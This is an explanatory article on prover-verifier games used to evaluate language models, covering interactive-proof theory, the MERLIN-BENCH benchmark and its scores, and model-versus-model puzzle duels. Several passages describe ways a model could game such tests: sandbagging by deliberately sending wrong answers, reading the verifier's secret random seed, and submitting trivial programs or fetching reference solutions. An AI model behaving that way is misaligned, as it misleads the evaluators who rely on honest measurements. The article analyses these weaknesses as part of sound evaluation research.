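# Prover-verifier games between language models as tests of their capabilities

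## What a prover-verifier game is and what it can measure

In a prover-verifier game, one player, the prover, makes a claim and tries to get the other, the verifier, to accept it. The verifier, usually the weaker player, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the claim. The design comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers have studied it since 1985 under the name of interactive proof. Machine-learning researchers later used neural networks, and then large language models, as one or both players. Training these models has been the main use so far, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). The game can also be used to test a model, which plays the prover while the evaluator counts how often the verifier accepts its claims.

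Such a test is useful because answer keys are scarce. Evaluators normally score a language model by comparing its answers with a list of correct ones. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a comparison of models across 30 languages, points out that these lists are expensive to extend, leak into training data and stop separating models once the best ones score near the top. Someone also has to know the answers to make the list. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) describe a strong system that writes code for hard programming tasks in a way that is difficult to trust, with only a weaker, trusted system available to check whether the code does what the task requires. The weaker system can't write the program itself, so it has no correct solution to compare the code with.

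One way around this is to score models on games, where success means reaching a goal under formal rules and nobody has to write reference answers. *Language Equality has a Price* does this with 14 dialogue games. A prover-verifier game is a game of this kind whose rules should also make it hard to win with a false claim.

### Proof by questioning

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. Suppose a prover claims that a traveller can visit 20 towns once each by existing roads and return to her starting point. The prover lists the towns in order, and the verifier checks the claim by looking up 20 roads on a map. A brute-force search for the route might have to go through $19!/2$ orders, about $6\times10^{16}$. Faster methods exist, but all known ones slow down steeply as the number of towns grows. Computer scientists call the prover's list a certificate. The class NP contains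 the problems whose true claims all have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the claim.

For other claims, nobody knows a short certificate. One example is "no such route exists", since listing a few failed routes doesn't rule out the rest. In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* proposed a looser kind of proof for such cases, in which the recipient must ask questions instead of just reading and has a very small probability of being misled. The 1989 journal version keeps three requirements from the ordinary notion of proof: true theorems should be possible to prove, false ones should be impossible (now, nearly impossible) to prove, and checking should be quick however long the proof took to find. László Babai independently developed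 a similar idea, the Arthur-Merlin game, in which Arthur is the verifier and Merlin is a powerful prover whom Arthur has no reason to trust.

Let $L$ be the set of true claims of some type, such as claims of the form "these two graphs differ". An interactive proof for $L$ consists of a protocol and a verifier $V$ that runs in polynomial time, generates its own random bits and meets two conditions.

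Completeness: some prover can get every true claim accepted with high probability.

$$\exists P\;\;\forall x\in L:\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon_c$$

Soundness: no prover can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

$$\forall P^*\;\;\forall x\notin L:\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ after talking to } P^*]\;\le\;\varepsilon_s$$

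The soundness error $\varepsilon_s$ is an upper bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. Textbook definitions allow both errors to be as large as 1/3, because repeating the protocol with new random choices reduces them.

Completeness requires only one good prover, while soundness must hold against every prover, including one that has unlimited computing power and lies at every turn. The verifier doesn't need to know the prover's program. As Goldwasser and colleagues observe, trusting the randomness of its own coin tosses is enough. This is useful when the prover is a neural network that nobody can read.

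The verifier's coin flips matter because, without them, the prover could predict every question, write out the whole conversation beforehand and hand it over as a certificate. Interaction would then add nothing to NP.

### Two graphs and a coin

The standard example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991). A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renaming, but nobody has found a short certificate that works in general for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic.

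Two graphs, $G_0$ and $G_1$, each have points numbered 1 to 6. The lines in $G_0$ are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1, which form a hexagon. The lines in $G_1$ are 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4, which form two separate triangles. Both graphs have six points, six lines and two lines at each point, so they can't be distinguished by simple counts. The prover claims that the graphs are not isomorphic.

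The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose a graph and gets $G_1$. It renames the points of $G_1$ at random, say 1→4, 2→1, 3→6, 4→2, 5→5, 6→3, and sends the prover the resulting lines in sorted order: 1–4, 1–6, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5, 4–6. The prover must say which graph they came from. It traces the lines from point 1 to 4, then to 6, and back to 1, which makes a triangle. Only $G_1$ has triangles, so it answers $G_1$, and the verifier checks this against the coin toss. A prover that can trace the lines will be right every time, so a true claim always passes.

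The claim becomes false if $G_1$ is replaced by the lines 1–3, 3–5, 5–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–1, because both graphs are then hexagons, even though they look different on paper. Six labelled points can form exactly 60 different hexagons, and a random renaming turns either graph into each of the 60 with equal probability. The list the prover receives therefore gives no information about the coin flip, so any prover answers correctly half the time. It passes $k$ independent rounds with probability $2^{-k}$, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for $k=20$.

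The verifier already knows the answer to its question because it made the question itself, so it never has to work out whether the graphs are isomorphic. Disguising a graph takes little computation, while seeing through the disguise may take a great deal, and the verifier only does the disguising. The exchange is unnecessary for graphs with six points, since anybody can trace a hexagon, but it may be useful for graphs with thousands.

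The protocol also depends on the coin staying secret. In Babai's version, the prover, Merlin, sees all the coin tosses of the verifier, Arthur, and could read the answer from them. Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that every claim with a secret-coin proof also has a public-coin proof, but it takes a different protocol. If a model being tested obtains the verifier's random seed, it can pass with any claim. Some risk of error also has to remain, since Goldreich and colleagues note that proofs with no chance of accepting a false claim exist only for problems in NP.

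Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (IP = PSPACE). The protocols behind this theorem use algebra, chiefly the sum-check protocol, instead of disguised graphs. The theorem shows which claims a test could include, but not whether any model would pass, because it allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no language model has.

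### From proof to test

In the theory of prover-verifier games, the verifier has to determine whether a claim is true, and the prover can be anything. An evaluator can use the same game to measure the prover by keeping the verifier and the set of claims fixed, having each model in turn act as the prover, and scoring it by how often the verifier accepts.

The most literal version is MERLIN-BENCH, which Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*. It has 100 cases from 15 families of problems, one of them graph non-isomorphism, played on graphs that in several cases have one to two thousand points. The verifier sends 24 disguised graphs in one batch and accepts only if the model names the source of every one, so the soundness error is $2^{-24}$, about one in 17 million. For each case $c$ let $I_c$ be 1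 if the verifier accepts, an audit of the transcript finds nothing wrong and the model has kept within its limits on time and tools. Otherwise $I_c$ is 0. The score over $N$ cases is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} I_c .$$

The two conditions above determine how to interpret such a number. Soundness holds against every prover, including the model under test, so an acceptance is strong evidence however the model works internally. Completeness requires only that some prover succeed, so the evaluator learns rather little if this particular model fails. Shu and colleagues remove one source of doubt by using protocols with perfect or nearly perfect completeness, in which a correct strategy almost never fails by chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a similar split in Self-Proving Models, an earlier design by Amit and colleagues. There, soundness must hold against every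 prover, while the model's success in convincing the verifier is averaged over a distribution of inputs.

The acceptance rate also penalizes occasional errors heavily. Suppose a model identifies each disguised graph correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. It passes a batch of 24 with probability $p^{24}$, which is 48% for $p=0.97$ and 8% for $p=0.9$. A model that is right nine times in ten would look respectable on an ordinary benchmark and nearly incompetent here. The 8% score is about right if the evaluator wants to know whether they can rely on the model to prove things, but it gives little indication of whether the model understands graph structure at all.

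The game is supposed to help evaluators who lack the answers, but MERLIN-BENCH generates only instances in which the claim is true, and its makers have a reference algorithm that can prove it. The scoring doesn't use that algorithm, but they could have kept an answer key.

Shu and colleagues sketch a mode in which the evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand whether a claim is true. The evaluator opens two separate sessions on the same problem. The model tries to prove the claim in one and its opposite in the other, and it earns credit when exactly one session ends in acceptance. If all error probabilities are at most $2^{-23}$, a model able to prove whichever side is true earns credit with probability at least $1-2^{-22}$, and a model able to prove neither earns it with probability at most $2^{-22}$. The evaluator learns which side is true from which one was accepted, so a test could include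 open problems, such as whether Conway's 99-graph, a certain highly regular graph on 99 points, exists. None of their reported scores uses this mode, and they concede that a problem on which every model gets zero doesn't show which model is better.

### What a model shows and what it can do

A model's capability is the best it can do on a task under some attainable condition, such as a better-worded request or extra training. Its performance is what it actually did on a given test. Evaluators interested in dangerous or valuable abilities care about capability, but they can observe only performance.

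Capability elicitation is any attempt to close that gap by getting a model to perform as well as it can. Prompt-based elicitation changes only the input, through instructions, worked examples, hints, or a prefilled start of the answer. Training-based elicitation changes the model's weights by fine-tuning it on examples or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for success.

Elicitation still matters in proof games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra passed 9 of the 40 interactive cases in MERLIN-BENCH with the standard instructions. When Shu and colleagues added practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, it passed 14. The advice contained no mathematics, and three repeat runs of the standard test had varied by less than one case around their average, so the model was probably already capable of solving the five extra cases. The model passed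 22 when it was also told how each instance was built and given a strategy for attacking it. This larger gain is harder to interpret, because the hints may have given the model knowledge it lacked.

A model can also deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which is called sandbagging. Soundness keeps a weak prover from passing for a strong one, but it doesn't protect against sandbagging, because a strong prover can pass for a weak one by sending wrong answers that the verifier rejects. Similarly, in the original definition the prover has no duty to convince the verifier that a false claim is false, as Goldwasser and colleagues state explicitly. Nor does the game give a model any way to prove that it can't do something. A high acceptance rate therefore establishes a minimum for the model's capability. A low rate may reflect inability, poor instructions or sandbagging, and we can't tell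 which from the rate alone.

Acceptance shows only that the model could produce the proof, not where the proof came from. Goldreich and colleagues remark that the prover's advantage over the verifier may be greater computing power or extra information about the input. A model that found the solution in its training data has the second kind of advantage, and the verifier will accept its proof just as readily. The evaluator has to control for the proof's source by other means, for example by generating fresh instances.

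### Who sits where

The name "prover-verifier game" comes from Anil and colleagues, who had small neural networks play it in 2021. Hammond and Adam-Day have since widened the definition to allow several provers and verifiers, and their conditions are useful for checking whether a set-up counts as a prover-verifier game. The deciding verifier must aim at the true answer but be unable to find it alone, while any of the provers could find it. The provers' interests must also differ at least partly from the verifier's, since otherwise the verifier could take their word.

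Language models can fill these seats in several ways, and the score does not always belong to the same player.

| Arrangement | What happens | Player under test |
|---|---|---|
| Program verifier | A model submits a proof or answers challenges, and fixed code checks it | The prover |
| Problem-setting duel | A proposer sets a problem and shows that it has a solution; a solver must then solve it | Both models, each relative to the other |
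| Model verifier | A language model questions the prover and gives the verdict | The pair, or the verifier alone |
| Two provers with a judge | Two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge | Mainly the judge, sometimes the debaters |
| Players trained on the game | Verdicts feed back into the training of the prover, the verifier or both | The trained players, and with them the training method |

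The classical theory applies almost fully only when the verifier is a program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the theory takes the verifier to be an algorithm that executes every check exactly, and fixed code can meet that assumption if it has no bugs. All the verifiers in MERLIN-BENCH are fixed code. One of them is the Lean proof checker, a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Shu and colleagues included it to show that skill at real-world formal verification correlates with the skill their more abstract cases measure.

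In a duel, the proposer invents the problems instead of the evaluator. It has to find a problem that it can solve and its opponent can't, so the duel tests its judgement of difficulty as well as its skill. However, a win only measures the models' ability relative to each other.

When the verifier is a language model, the acceptance rate reflects both the prover's ability and the verifier's mistakes. A persuasive prover with a gullible verifier can have the same acceptance rate as a competent prover with a careful verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) instead studies the verdict itself, using off-the-shelf models on expert questions to test whether the verifier's verdict separates reliable answers from those the system should withhold. Adding a second prover is an attempt to help such a verifier by creating an incentive to point out errors. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called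 it debate. The natural measure is how much more often the verifier picks the right answer with the debate than without it.

When the game is used to train the models, experimenters look at whether the prover has become easier to check and the verifier harder to fool. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes its aim as training a prover whose reasoning a less capable verifier can reliably check. Because training changes the prover's weights, it can also act as training-based elicitation, and the final acceptance rate applies to the trained prover rather than the original model.

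## Testing a model as prover against a program that checks it

Shu and colleagues build each of MERLIN-BENCH's 100 cases from five parts: a written description of the problem, a generator that produces instances of it, a protocol that fixes who sends which message and when, a verifier, and a list of resource limits.

For each evaluation, the generator produces a new instance from a random seed. A new seed changes the labels and numbers, so a model can't pass by recalling a published solution, though it may well recall the method. The difficulty hardly changes from seed to seed. The evaluator puts the instance, the description and the message formats into a folder and starts the verifier as a small server on the same machine. The model works as an agent, meaning it can write and run programs inside that folder to prepare its messages.

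The model has 600 seconds from when the verifier loads, including the time it spends reading the task and the time the verifier spends on its last check. It can't try again after a rejection. An attempt scores only if it is what Shu and colleagues call a strict pass, meaning that the verifier accepts the proof and the run passes the transcript audit and breaks no limits. The instructions forbid the model to look outside its folder for the reference solution, so a proof obtained that way shouldn't count even if the verifier accepts it.

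### Three tiers of cases

In each of the 36 Tier 1 cases, the model must send a single message containing a certificate. In one family of cases, it must find the largest possible flow from a source to a sink through a network of one-way pipes, each with a maximum capacity. The model reports the amount flowing through each pipe, along with a set of junctions that includes the source but not the sink. No flow can exceed the total capacity of the pipes leading out of such a set. If that capacity equals the reported flow, the flow must be the largest possible, and the verifier only has to add up numbers to confirm this.

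Tier 2 has 40 cases in which the model must send a message before it receives the random choice the verifier will use to check it.

| Tier 2 family | Cases | What the model has to prove | Soundness error below or equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph non-isomorphism | 7 | Two graphs differ, whatever their points are called | $2^{-24}$ |
| Sum-check | 7 | A sum over all settings of 288 to 400 yes/no variables has a certain value | $2^{-50}$ |
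| Circuit evaluation | 7 | A large arithmetic circuit has a certain output | $2^{-49}$ |
| Circuit image size | 6 | A circuit can produce at least a certain number of different outputs | $2^{-23}$ |
| Quantified formulas | 6 | A statement of the form "for every … there is …" is true | $2^{-49}$ |
| Hamiltonicity | 7 | A graph has a round trip that visits every point once | $2^{-24}$ |

The weakest of these bounds, for circuit image size, is $e^{-16}$, slightly below $2^{-23}$, or about one in 8 million. Five of the families have perfect completeness, but in the image-size family a correct strategy can fail by chance, with probability below $10^{-10}$.

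Some of the interaction is there for the sake of the test. A model that has found a round trip through a graph could send it to the verifier, but the test requires an exchange of disguised graphs instead. The image-size circuits have at most 12 input bits, so the verifier could try all 4,096 inputs and count the outputs itself. These circuits therefore don't meet Hammond and Adam-Day's condition that the verifier be unable to find the answer alone. This matters little if the aim is to see whether a model can carry out a protocol, but it does mean that a task can be interactive even when the verifier could solve it alone.

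Tier 3 uses three existing verification tools, with eight cases for each. In the Lean cases, the model submits a formal mathematical proof, and the evaluator rejects any that relies on additional axioms or on "sorry", a keyword that lets an unfinished proof compile. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification for every permitted input. DRAT is a format for logs showing that a logical formula has no solution. The formulas describe small hardware circuits, such as the controller of a queue, and a valid log proves that the circuit can't reach a bad state within a fixed number of clock steps. Each of the 24 cases takes only one submission, so Shu and colleagues concede that these cases aren't interactive proofs in the technical sense.

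### A sum-check proof from instance to verdict

The sum-check family has a protocol that fits on a page if the numbers are small. Take two variables, $x$ and $y$, which can each be 0 or 1, and give each combination a weight: 2 for $(0,0)$, 8 for $(0,1)$, 3 for $(1,0)$ and 12 for $(1,1)$. The prover claims that the weights add up to 25. Both players can write the table as a polynomial,

$$g(x,y)=(2+x)(1+3y),$$

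which gives the right weight at each of the four combinations and can also be evaluated at any other numbers.

The prover keeps $x$ as a variable, $T$, and sums over $y$ to get $q_0(T)=g(T,0)+g(T,1)=10+5T$, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier checks that $q_0(0)+q_0(1)=10+15=25$, draws a random number, say 7, and computes $q_0(7)=45$. The prover must now show that $g(7,0)+g(7,1)=45$, a claim with one variable fewer. It sends $q_1(T)=g(7,T)=9+27T$. The verifier checks that $q_1(0)+q_1(1)=9+36=45$, draws another random number, say 4, and computes $q_1(4)=117$. No variables remain, so the verifier computes $g(7,4)=9\times13=117$ directly and accepts because the two values match.

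Suppose instead that the prover claims 26. It needs a first polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 26, such as $10+6T$. But at 7 this gives 52, where the true value is 45, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. It could send $9+34T$, which passes the check because $9+43=52$. At 4 this gives 145, but the verifier computes 117, so the proof fails. The prover can succeed only if the verifier draws a number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree, and there is at most one such number in each round because two different straight lines meet at most once.

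The protocol in MERLIN-BENCH works the same way, with all arithmetic done modulo the prime $p=2^{61}-1$ and polynomials of degree at most five. Let $C_0$ be the claimed sum and $r_i$ the random number that the verifier draws after it has recorded the polynomial $q_i$. In each round it checks and then updates the claim:

$$q_i(0)+q_i(1)=C_i,\qquad C_{i+1}=q_i(r_i).$$

Two different polynomials of degree five agree at no more than five points, so a cheating prover has at most a $5/p$ chance of going undetected in each round. Over $m$ rounds, the soundness error is at most $5m/p$.

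One of the seven cases has 384 variables and 768 tables, each of which assigns four weights to a pair of variables. The weight of a complete setting is the product of the 768 entries it selects, and there are $2^{384}$ settings to add up. No computer can do that directly. However, the generator made every table by multiplying one pair of small numbers by another, as in the toy table above, where $2\times12=8\times3$. Each table therefore splits into a part for one variable and a part for the other. If $A_v(0)$ and $A_v(1)$ collect all the parts belonging to variable $v$, the impossible sum turns into a product of 384 easy ones:

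$$Z=\prod_{v}\bigl(A_v(0)+A_v(1)\bigr).$$

The model doesn't get this hint. It receives the tables after the generator has renamed the variables, swapped 0 and 1 for some of them, and shuffled the list. These changes don't remove the shortcut, and a model that tests whether the tables factor will find it.

To run the proof, the model then chooses an order for the variables, states $Z$ and goes through 384 rounds. In each round it sends six coefficients, including zeros, and waits for the verifier's next number. After the last round, the verifier evaluates all 768 tables at the 384 random numbers and compares the result with the final claim, without using a stored answer. The verifier would accept a wrong value of $Z$ with a probability of at most $5\times384/p$, about $8\times10^{-16}$. An honest model that gets one coefficient wrong will almost certainly fail too, and it gets no credit for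 having found $Z$. A short program can handle the rounds quickly, so the hard part is seeing the shortcut and writing a correct program within ten minutes.

### Scores

Shu and colleagues tested ten models at high reasoning effort. Each ran in a harness, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. They used OpenAI's Codex for most of the models and Anthropic's Claude Code for the two Claude models. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in both DeepSeek's own harness and Codex.

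| Model | Harness | Tier 1 (36) | Tier 2 (40) | Tier 3 (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | Claude Code | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | Claude Code | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
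| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Codex | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Sol and Terra also went through the whole benchmark three times. Sol averaged 62.0 (standard deviation 2.0) and Terra 41.3 (standard deviation 2.9). Shu and colleagues call the scores highly reliable on this basis. The scores do seem reliable enough to separate the top three systems from the others, but not to establish Sol's three-point lead over Claude 5 Opus. Sol's 24 on the interactive cases is also three above its own average of 21.0 on them, so its lead over Opus in that tier may be about half what the table suggests.

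Scores varied most on the interactive tier, from 3 passes to 24. On the certificates, the eight systems below the top three all scored between 16 and 20.

Across the 11 combinations of model and harness, those that solved more abstract problems in Tiers 1 and 2 also tended to solve more cases with real verification tools in Tier 3 (rank correlation 0.834). Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that both kinds of task draw on the same underlying ability.

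The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Much of it comes from the three best systems beating the other eight in both parts. Among those three, the order reverses, from Sol, Opus, Sonnet on the abstract problems to Sonnet, Opus, Sol on the real tools. Recalculated from the table for the other eight alone, the correlation is about 0.65. Two of the 11 combinations also share a model. And better models tend to be better at most things, so MERLIN-BENCH would probably correlate similarly with many tests that have nothing to do with proofs.

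The harness complicates comparisons between models, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the score belongs to the whole agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 36 cases in its own harness and 32 in Codex. A difference of four isn't far outside the variation between repeated runs, but the loss was concentrated in the interactive tier, where it fell from 12 to 7. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in their own makers' harnesses, while Kimi K3 and the GLM models ran in OpenAI's, and it's hard to say how much of Kimi's low score this explains.

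### Wrong methods and faulty execution

A model may fail a case because it did not know how to prove the claim, or because it knew how but made a mistake. Shu and colleagues examined Sol's and Terra's runs on the 40 interactive cases to find out which. They judged whether each failed run had a workable method, and separately whether it contained an execution fault, such as a malformed message, a lost challenge or a breach of the resource limits.

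| Outcome on the 40 interactive cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 9 |
| Failed with a workable method | 8 | 7 |
| Failed without a workable method | 8 | 24 |
| Failed runs with an execution fault | 7 | 18 |

Execution faults occurred in 44% of Sol's failed runs and 58% of Terra's, and Shu and colleagues describe them as a major bottleneck. But at least 11 of Terra's 18 runs with an execution fault also lacked a workable method, since only seven of its failed runs had one. By these labels, perfect execution would have prevented at most seven of Terra's 31 failures. The true number could be somewhat higher, because a malformed message can end a run before the model shows a method. Half of Sol's failed runs had a workable method.

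Sol's successful runs took 269 seconds on average. Its failed runs took 532, close to the limit of 600, which suggests that it often kept searching until time ran out. Terra's failed runs ended earlier, after 436 seconds on average, perhaps partly because execution faults cut them short. The score partly measures speed, and a limit longer than the ten minutes the designers chose might raise Sol's score without any change in the model.

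### What tools contribute

To see how much the models rely on programs, Shu and colleagues removed every tool except the channel to the verifier for three of the certificate families, 18 cases in total. The model received the complete instance as text and had to reply with the certificate. Sol fell from 12 passes to 2 and Terra from 10 to 2, and all the remaining passes were on small instances.

Without a computer, the models may fail because the answers are too long to write out, even if they can reason about the problems. One of the pipe networks has 24,704 pipes, and the certificate must give a flow for each. A person who understood the problem perfectly would also fail to write that out in ten minutes. The experiment shows that MERLIN-BENCH measures agents with tools, as its designers wanted, but it can't distinguish a lack of insight from the difficulty of writing so much.

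With tools, however, easy problems stop being informative. The three GPT-5.6 models solved 17, 17 and 18 of 18 cases drawn from problems with well-known fast algorithms. Shu and colleagues therefore argue for using harder classes of problems, up to those that interactive proofs can verify. But one of the easy families, pipe networks, also makes up six of the 36 cases in Tier 1.

MERLIN-BENCH draws its problems from hard classes, in which an arbitrary instance may be hopeless to solve, but none of its own instances are arbitrary. For each one, the designers found a special structure in the literature that makes the problem fast to solve, built the instance around it and disguised the result. The 384-variable sum is a typical example. A high score therefore indicates that an agent is good at recognising hidden structure and turning it into working code. It is weak evidence of how the agent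 would cope with an instance that nobody had designed to be solvable.

### Only true claims, and only selected cases

Because every scored instance is true, being able to tell true claims from false ones gives a model no advantage over assuming that every claim it has to prove is true.

This limits how useful the score is in practice. For example, all eight circuits in the DRAT cases are safe. An engineer checking a new circuit doesn't know whether it is safe, and most needs to find out if it isn't. The right response to an unsafe circuit is a sequence of inputs that triggers the fault, and an agent could pass all eight cases without showing that it can find one. When a model can't prove a claim because the claim is false, the scores also don't show whether the model reports this, keeps trying until time runs out, or submits something it has reason to think is wrong.

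The objection applies to some cases more than others. In the sum-check and circuit-evaluation families, which make up 14 of the 40 interactive cases, the model supplies a number itself, and a wrong number makes its claim false. Soundness stops that wrong number from earning a point. In the other 26 cases the claim is true whatever the model does, so soundness, which is a guarantee about false claims, doesn't strictly apply. A weak model fails those cases because it can't produce the right messages.

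Shu and colleagues did test both directions on a small scale. Their set of easy problems includes six logical formulas, four with a solution and two without. For each formula, the model had to work out whether a solution exists and send either a solution or a proof that there is none. All three GPT-5.6 models were right on all six. So a two-sided test is feasible where both answers have certificates. The harder families would need something like the paired sessions that Shu and colleagues propose but haven't scored.

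How cases were selected for the benchmark also affects what a score of 62 means. An AI agent constructed the cases, including the verifiers' code. Each case then had to pass two trials before human reviewers checked it. First, GPT-5.6 Sol received the hidden structure and the reference solution and had to complete the proof within 600 seconds. Then at least one weaker model, working from the ordinary instructions, had to fail.

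Sol has therefore completed every case in the benchmark at least once with help, so its 38 failures without help can't mean that the protocols are too complicated for it to execute. The trials also tie the scale to Sol's abilities. The designers left out any case that Sol couldn't finish even when given the solution, so a model better than Sol at long protocols can't show it on those cases. They also dropped cases that all the weaker models solved, which makes weak models look worse than they would on an unfiltered sample. If those models were among the ten that Shu and colleagues later tested, the selection directly lowered their scores. The totals are useful for comparing agents on this set of cases, but Sol's 62% isn't an estimate of the share of provable claims it can prove.

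### Answers alone, and other tests with a program verifier

Earlier benchmarks such as NLGraph, which poses graph problems in ordinary language, ask for an answer. How much a proof adds to this depends on the question. A model that guesses whether two graphs differ will be right half the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that it can solve the problem, while a single accepted proof is strong evidence. But a model can't realistically guess the value of a sum modulo $2^{61}-1$. If the evaluator already knows that value, as in MERLIN-BENCH, stating it correctly is nearly as much evidence that the model solved the problem as going on to complete 384 rounds. The rounds also test whether the model can demonstrate the result to somebody who doesn't know it.

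Shu and colleagues conclude that this second step is a serious bottleneck in its own right. They didn't test an answer-only version of the same cases, which would have measured the gap directly, so the best evidence is the 15 runs, eight by Sol and seven by Terra, in which the model had a workable method and still failed.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in the verification languages Dafny, Lean and Verus, similarly requires a model to supply both a correct program and a proof of it. Ordinary coding benchmarks run a program on a finite set of tests, but in *AlgoVeri* the verifier must certify it for all possible inputs. A correct program therefore fails if the model can't supply the proof, for instance because it has left out a loop invariant (a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats). The paper argues that its pass rates therefore measure mathematical reasoning,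 but they must also measure fluency in the verification language. MERLIN-BENCH was meant to avoid depending on such fluency by using abstract protocols, but the number of malformed messages and similar faults suggests that its message formats have brought some of that dependence back.

*AlgoVeri* adds a check on the meaning of each accepted program, to filter out cheating and submissions that replace the intended algorithm with a trivial one. MERLIN-BENCH could benefit from a similar check. In one of its Dafny cases, the model must write a program that moves the negative numbers in a list to the front while keeping their order, and the program is allowed to call the two functions that define the correct output. A submission that joins their results would seem to meet the specification with almost no work. The verifier would be right to accept it, but an evaluator would learn very little about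 the model from the pass.

Tests also differ in how many attempts they give a model. *VerifyThisBench* (2025), which has models write a program, its specification and its proof together, reports results for a first attempt and after feedback from the verifier. With CBMC, a checker for C programs, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 8.4% to 25.3% by the fifth attempt. In Dafny, a Claude model went from 3.9% to 11.0%. These models are old now, but a threefold increase suggests that first-attempt scores and scores with feedback measure different things. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which takes its Lean tasks from whole software projects, also lets general-purpose models repair proofs that the compiler has rejected. MERLIN-BENCH gives one attempt, but an agent with tools can test a certificate against the published rules before sending it, and is instructed to leave time for this.

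All these tests depend on having claims that a program can check. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks for proofs of research-level theorems in ordinary prose, and also scores them by whether a verifier accepts them. Because the proofs are not formal, it has to establish by experiment how reliable that verifier is. One of the paper's authors reviewed ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5 and found all ten correct. Even if the ten were a random sample, up to a quarter of accepted proofs could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. The bound for the weakest protocol in MERLIN-BENCH is one in 8 million.

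*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests how much software maintenance can be put into a form that a program can check. Its system turns problems reported on GitHub into formal specifications with checkable proofs. It succeeded on 242 of 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of larger repairs, under every verification tool used. In 22 of the other 24, the fix didn't change anything that a specification of inputs and outputs can capture, usually because it only renamed or moved code. The 91% success rate is higher than one might expect for everyday programming, but it applies to problems for which somebody had already written the correct fix.

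## Models that set problems for each other

A person had to design each problem in MERLIN-BENCH and know a shortcut that made it solvable. Models can instead write problems for each other. Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy built their reputations in similar contests, where each set problems for his rival and had to be able to solve his own. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) adapts these contests into a test for language models.

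Two models alternate as proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python function that returns true or false, and supplies an input for which it returns true. The solver sees the function but not the proposer's input, and must find an input that also makes it return true. A program checks both inputs by running the function on them.

### One round, three outcomes

Suppose the proposer multiplies 103 by 131, gets 13,493, and writes this puzzle:

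```python
def mystery(x):
    return 1 < x < 13493 and 13493 % x == 0
```

The function returns true if $x$ lies between 1 and 13,493 and divides 13,493 with no remainder. The proposer gives 103 as its sample solution, and the program confirms that it works.

If the solver answers 113, the function returns false and the proposer scores a point. If the solver answers 131, the round is a draw, because any working input is accepted. An answer of 6746.5 would also work, since it is exactly half of 13,493 and the function doesn't require a whole number. Real rounds have also ended with unintended answers. In one, DeepSeek V3.2 built a puzzle meant to require some number theory, and GPT-5.5 found that 1 satisfied it.

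Suppose the proposer makes a multiplication error and writes 13,483 in the function. Dividing that by 103 leaves a remainder of 93, so the sample solution fails and the solver gets the point without having to answer. The puzzle is solvable, because 13,483 is 97 × 139, but the proposer hasn't shown this.

The proposer is therefore a prover. It claims that some input makes the function return true, and its sample solution is the certificate for that claim. The Python interpreter is the verifier, so the soundness error is zero unless the software has a bug. The solver then tries to prove the same claim to the same verifier, without the advantage of having built the puzzle.

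The certificate shows that a solution exists, but not that the puzzle is too hard for the opponent. The only evidence of that is a single failed attempt, and attempts can fail for trivial reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 once lost a round because it put formatting marks around the intended answer.

Under these rules, a model earns no points for solving puzzles. It scores only when its opponent fails to solve its puzzle or when its opponent's own sample solution fails, so a model that solves every puzzle but sets easy ones depends on other models' mistakes to win.

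### From duels to ratings

The model with more points at the end wins the duel, whatever the margin. Henniger and Poesia convert the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

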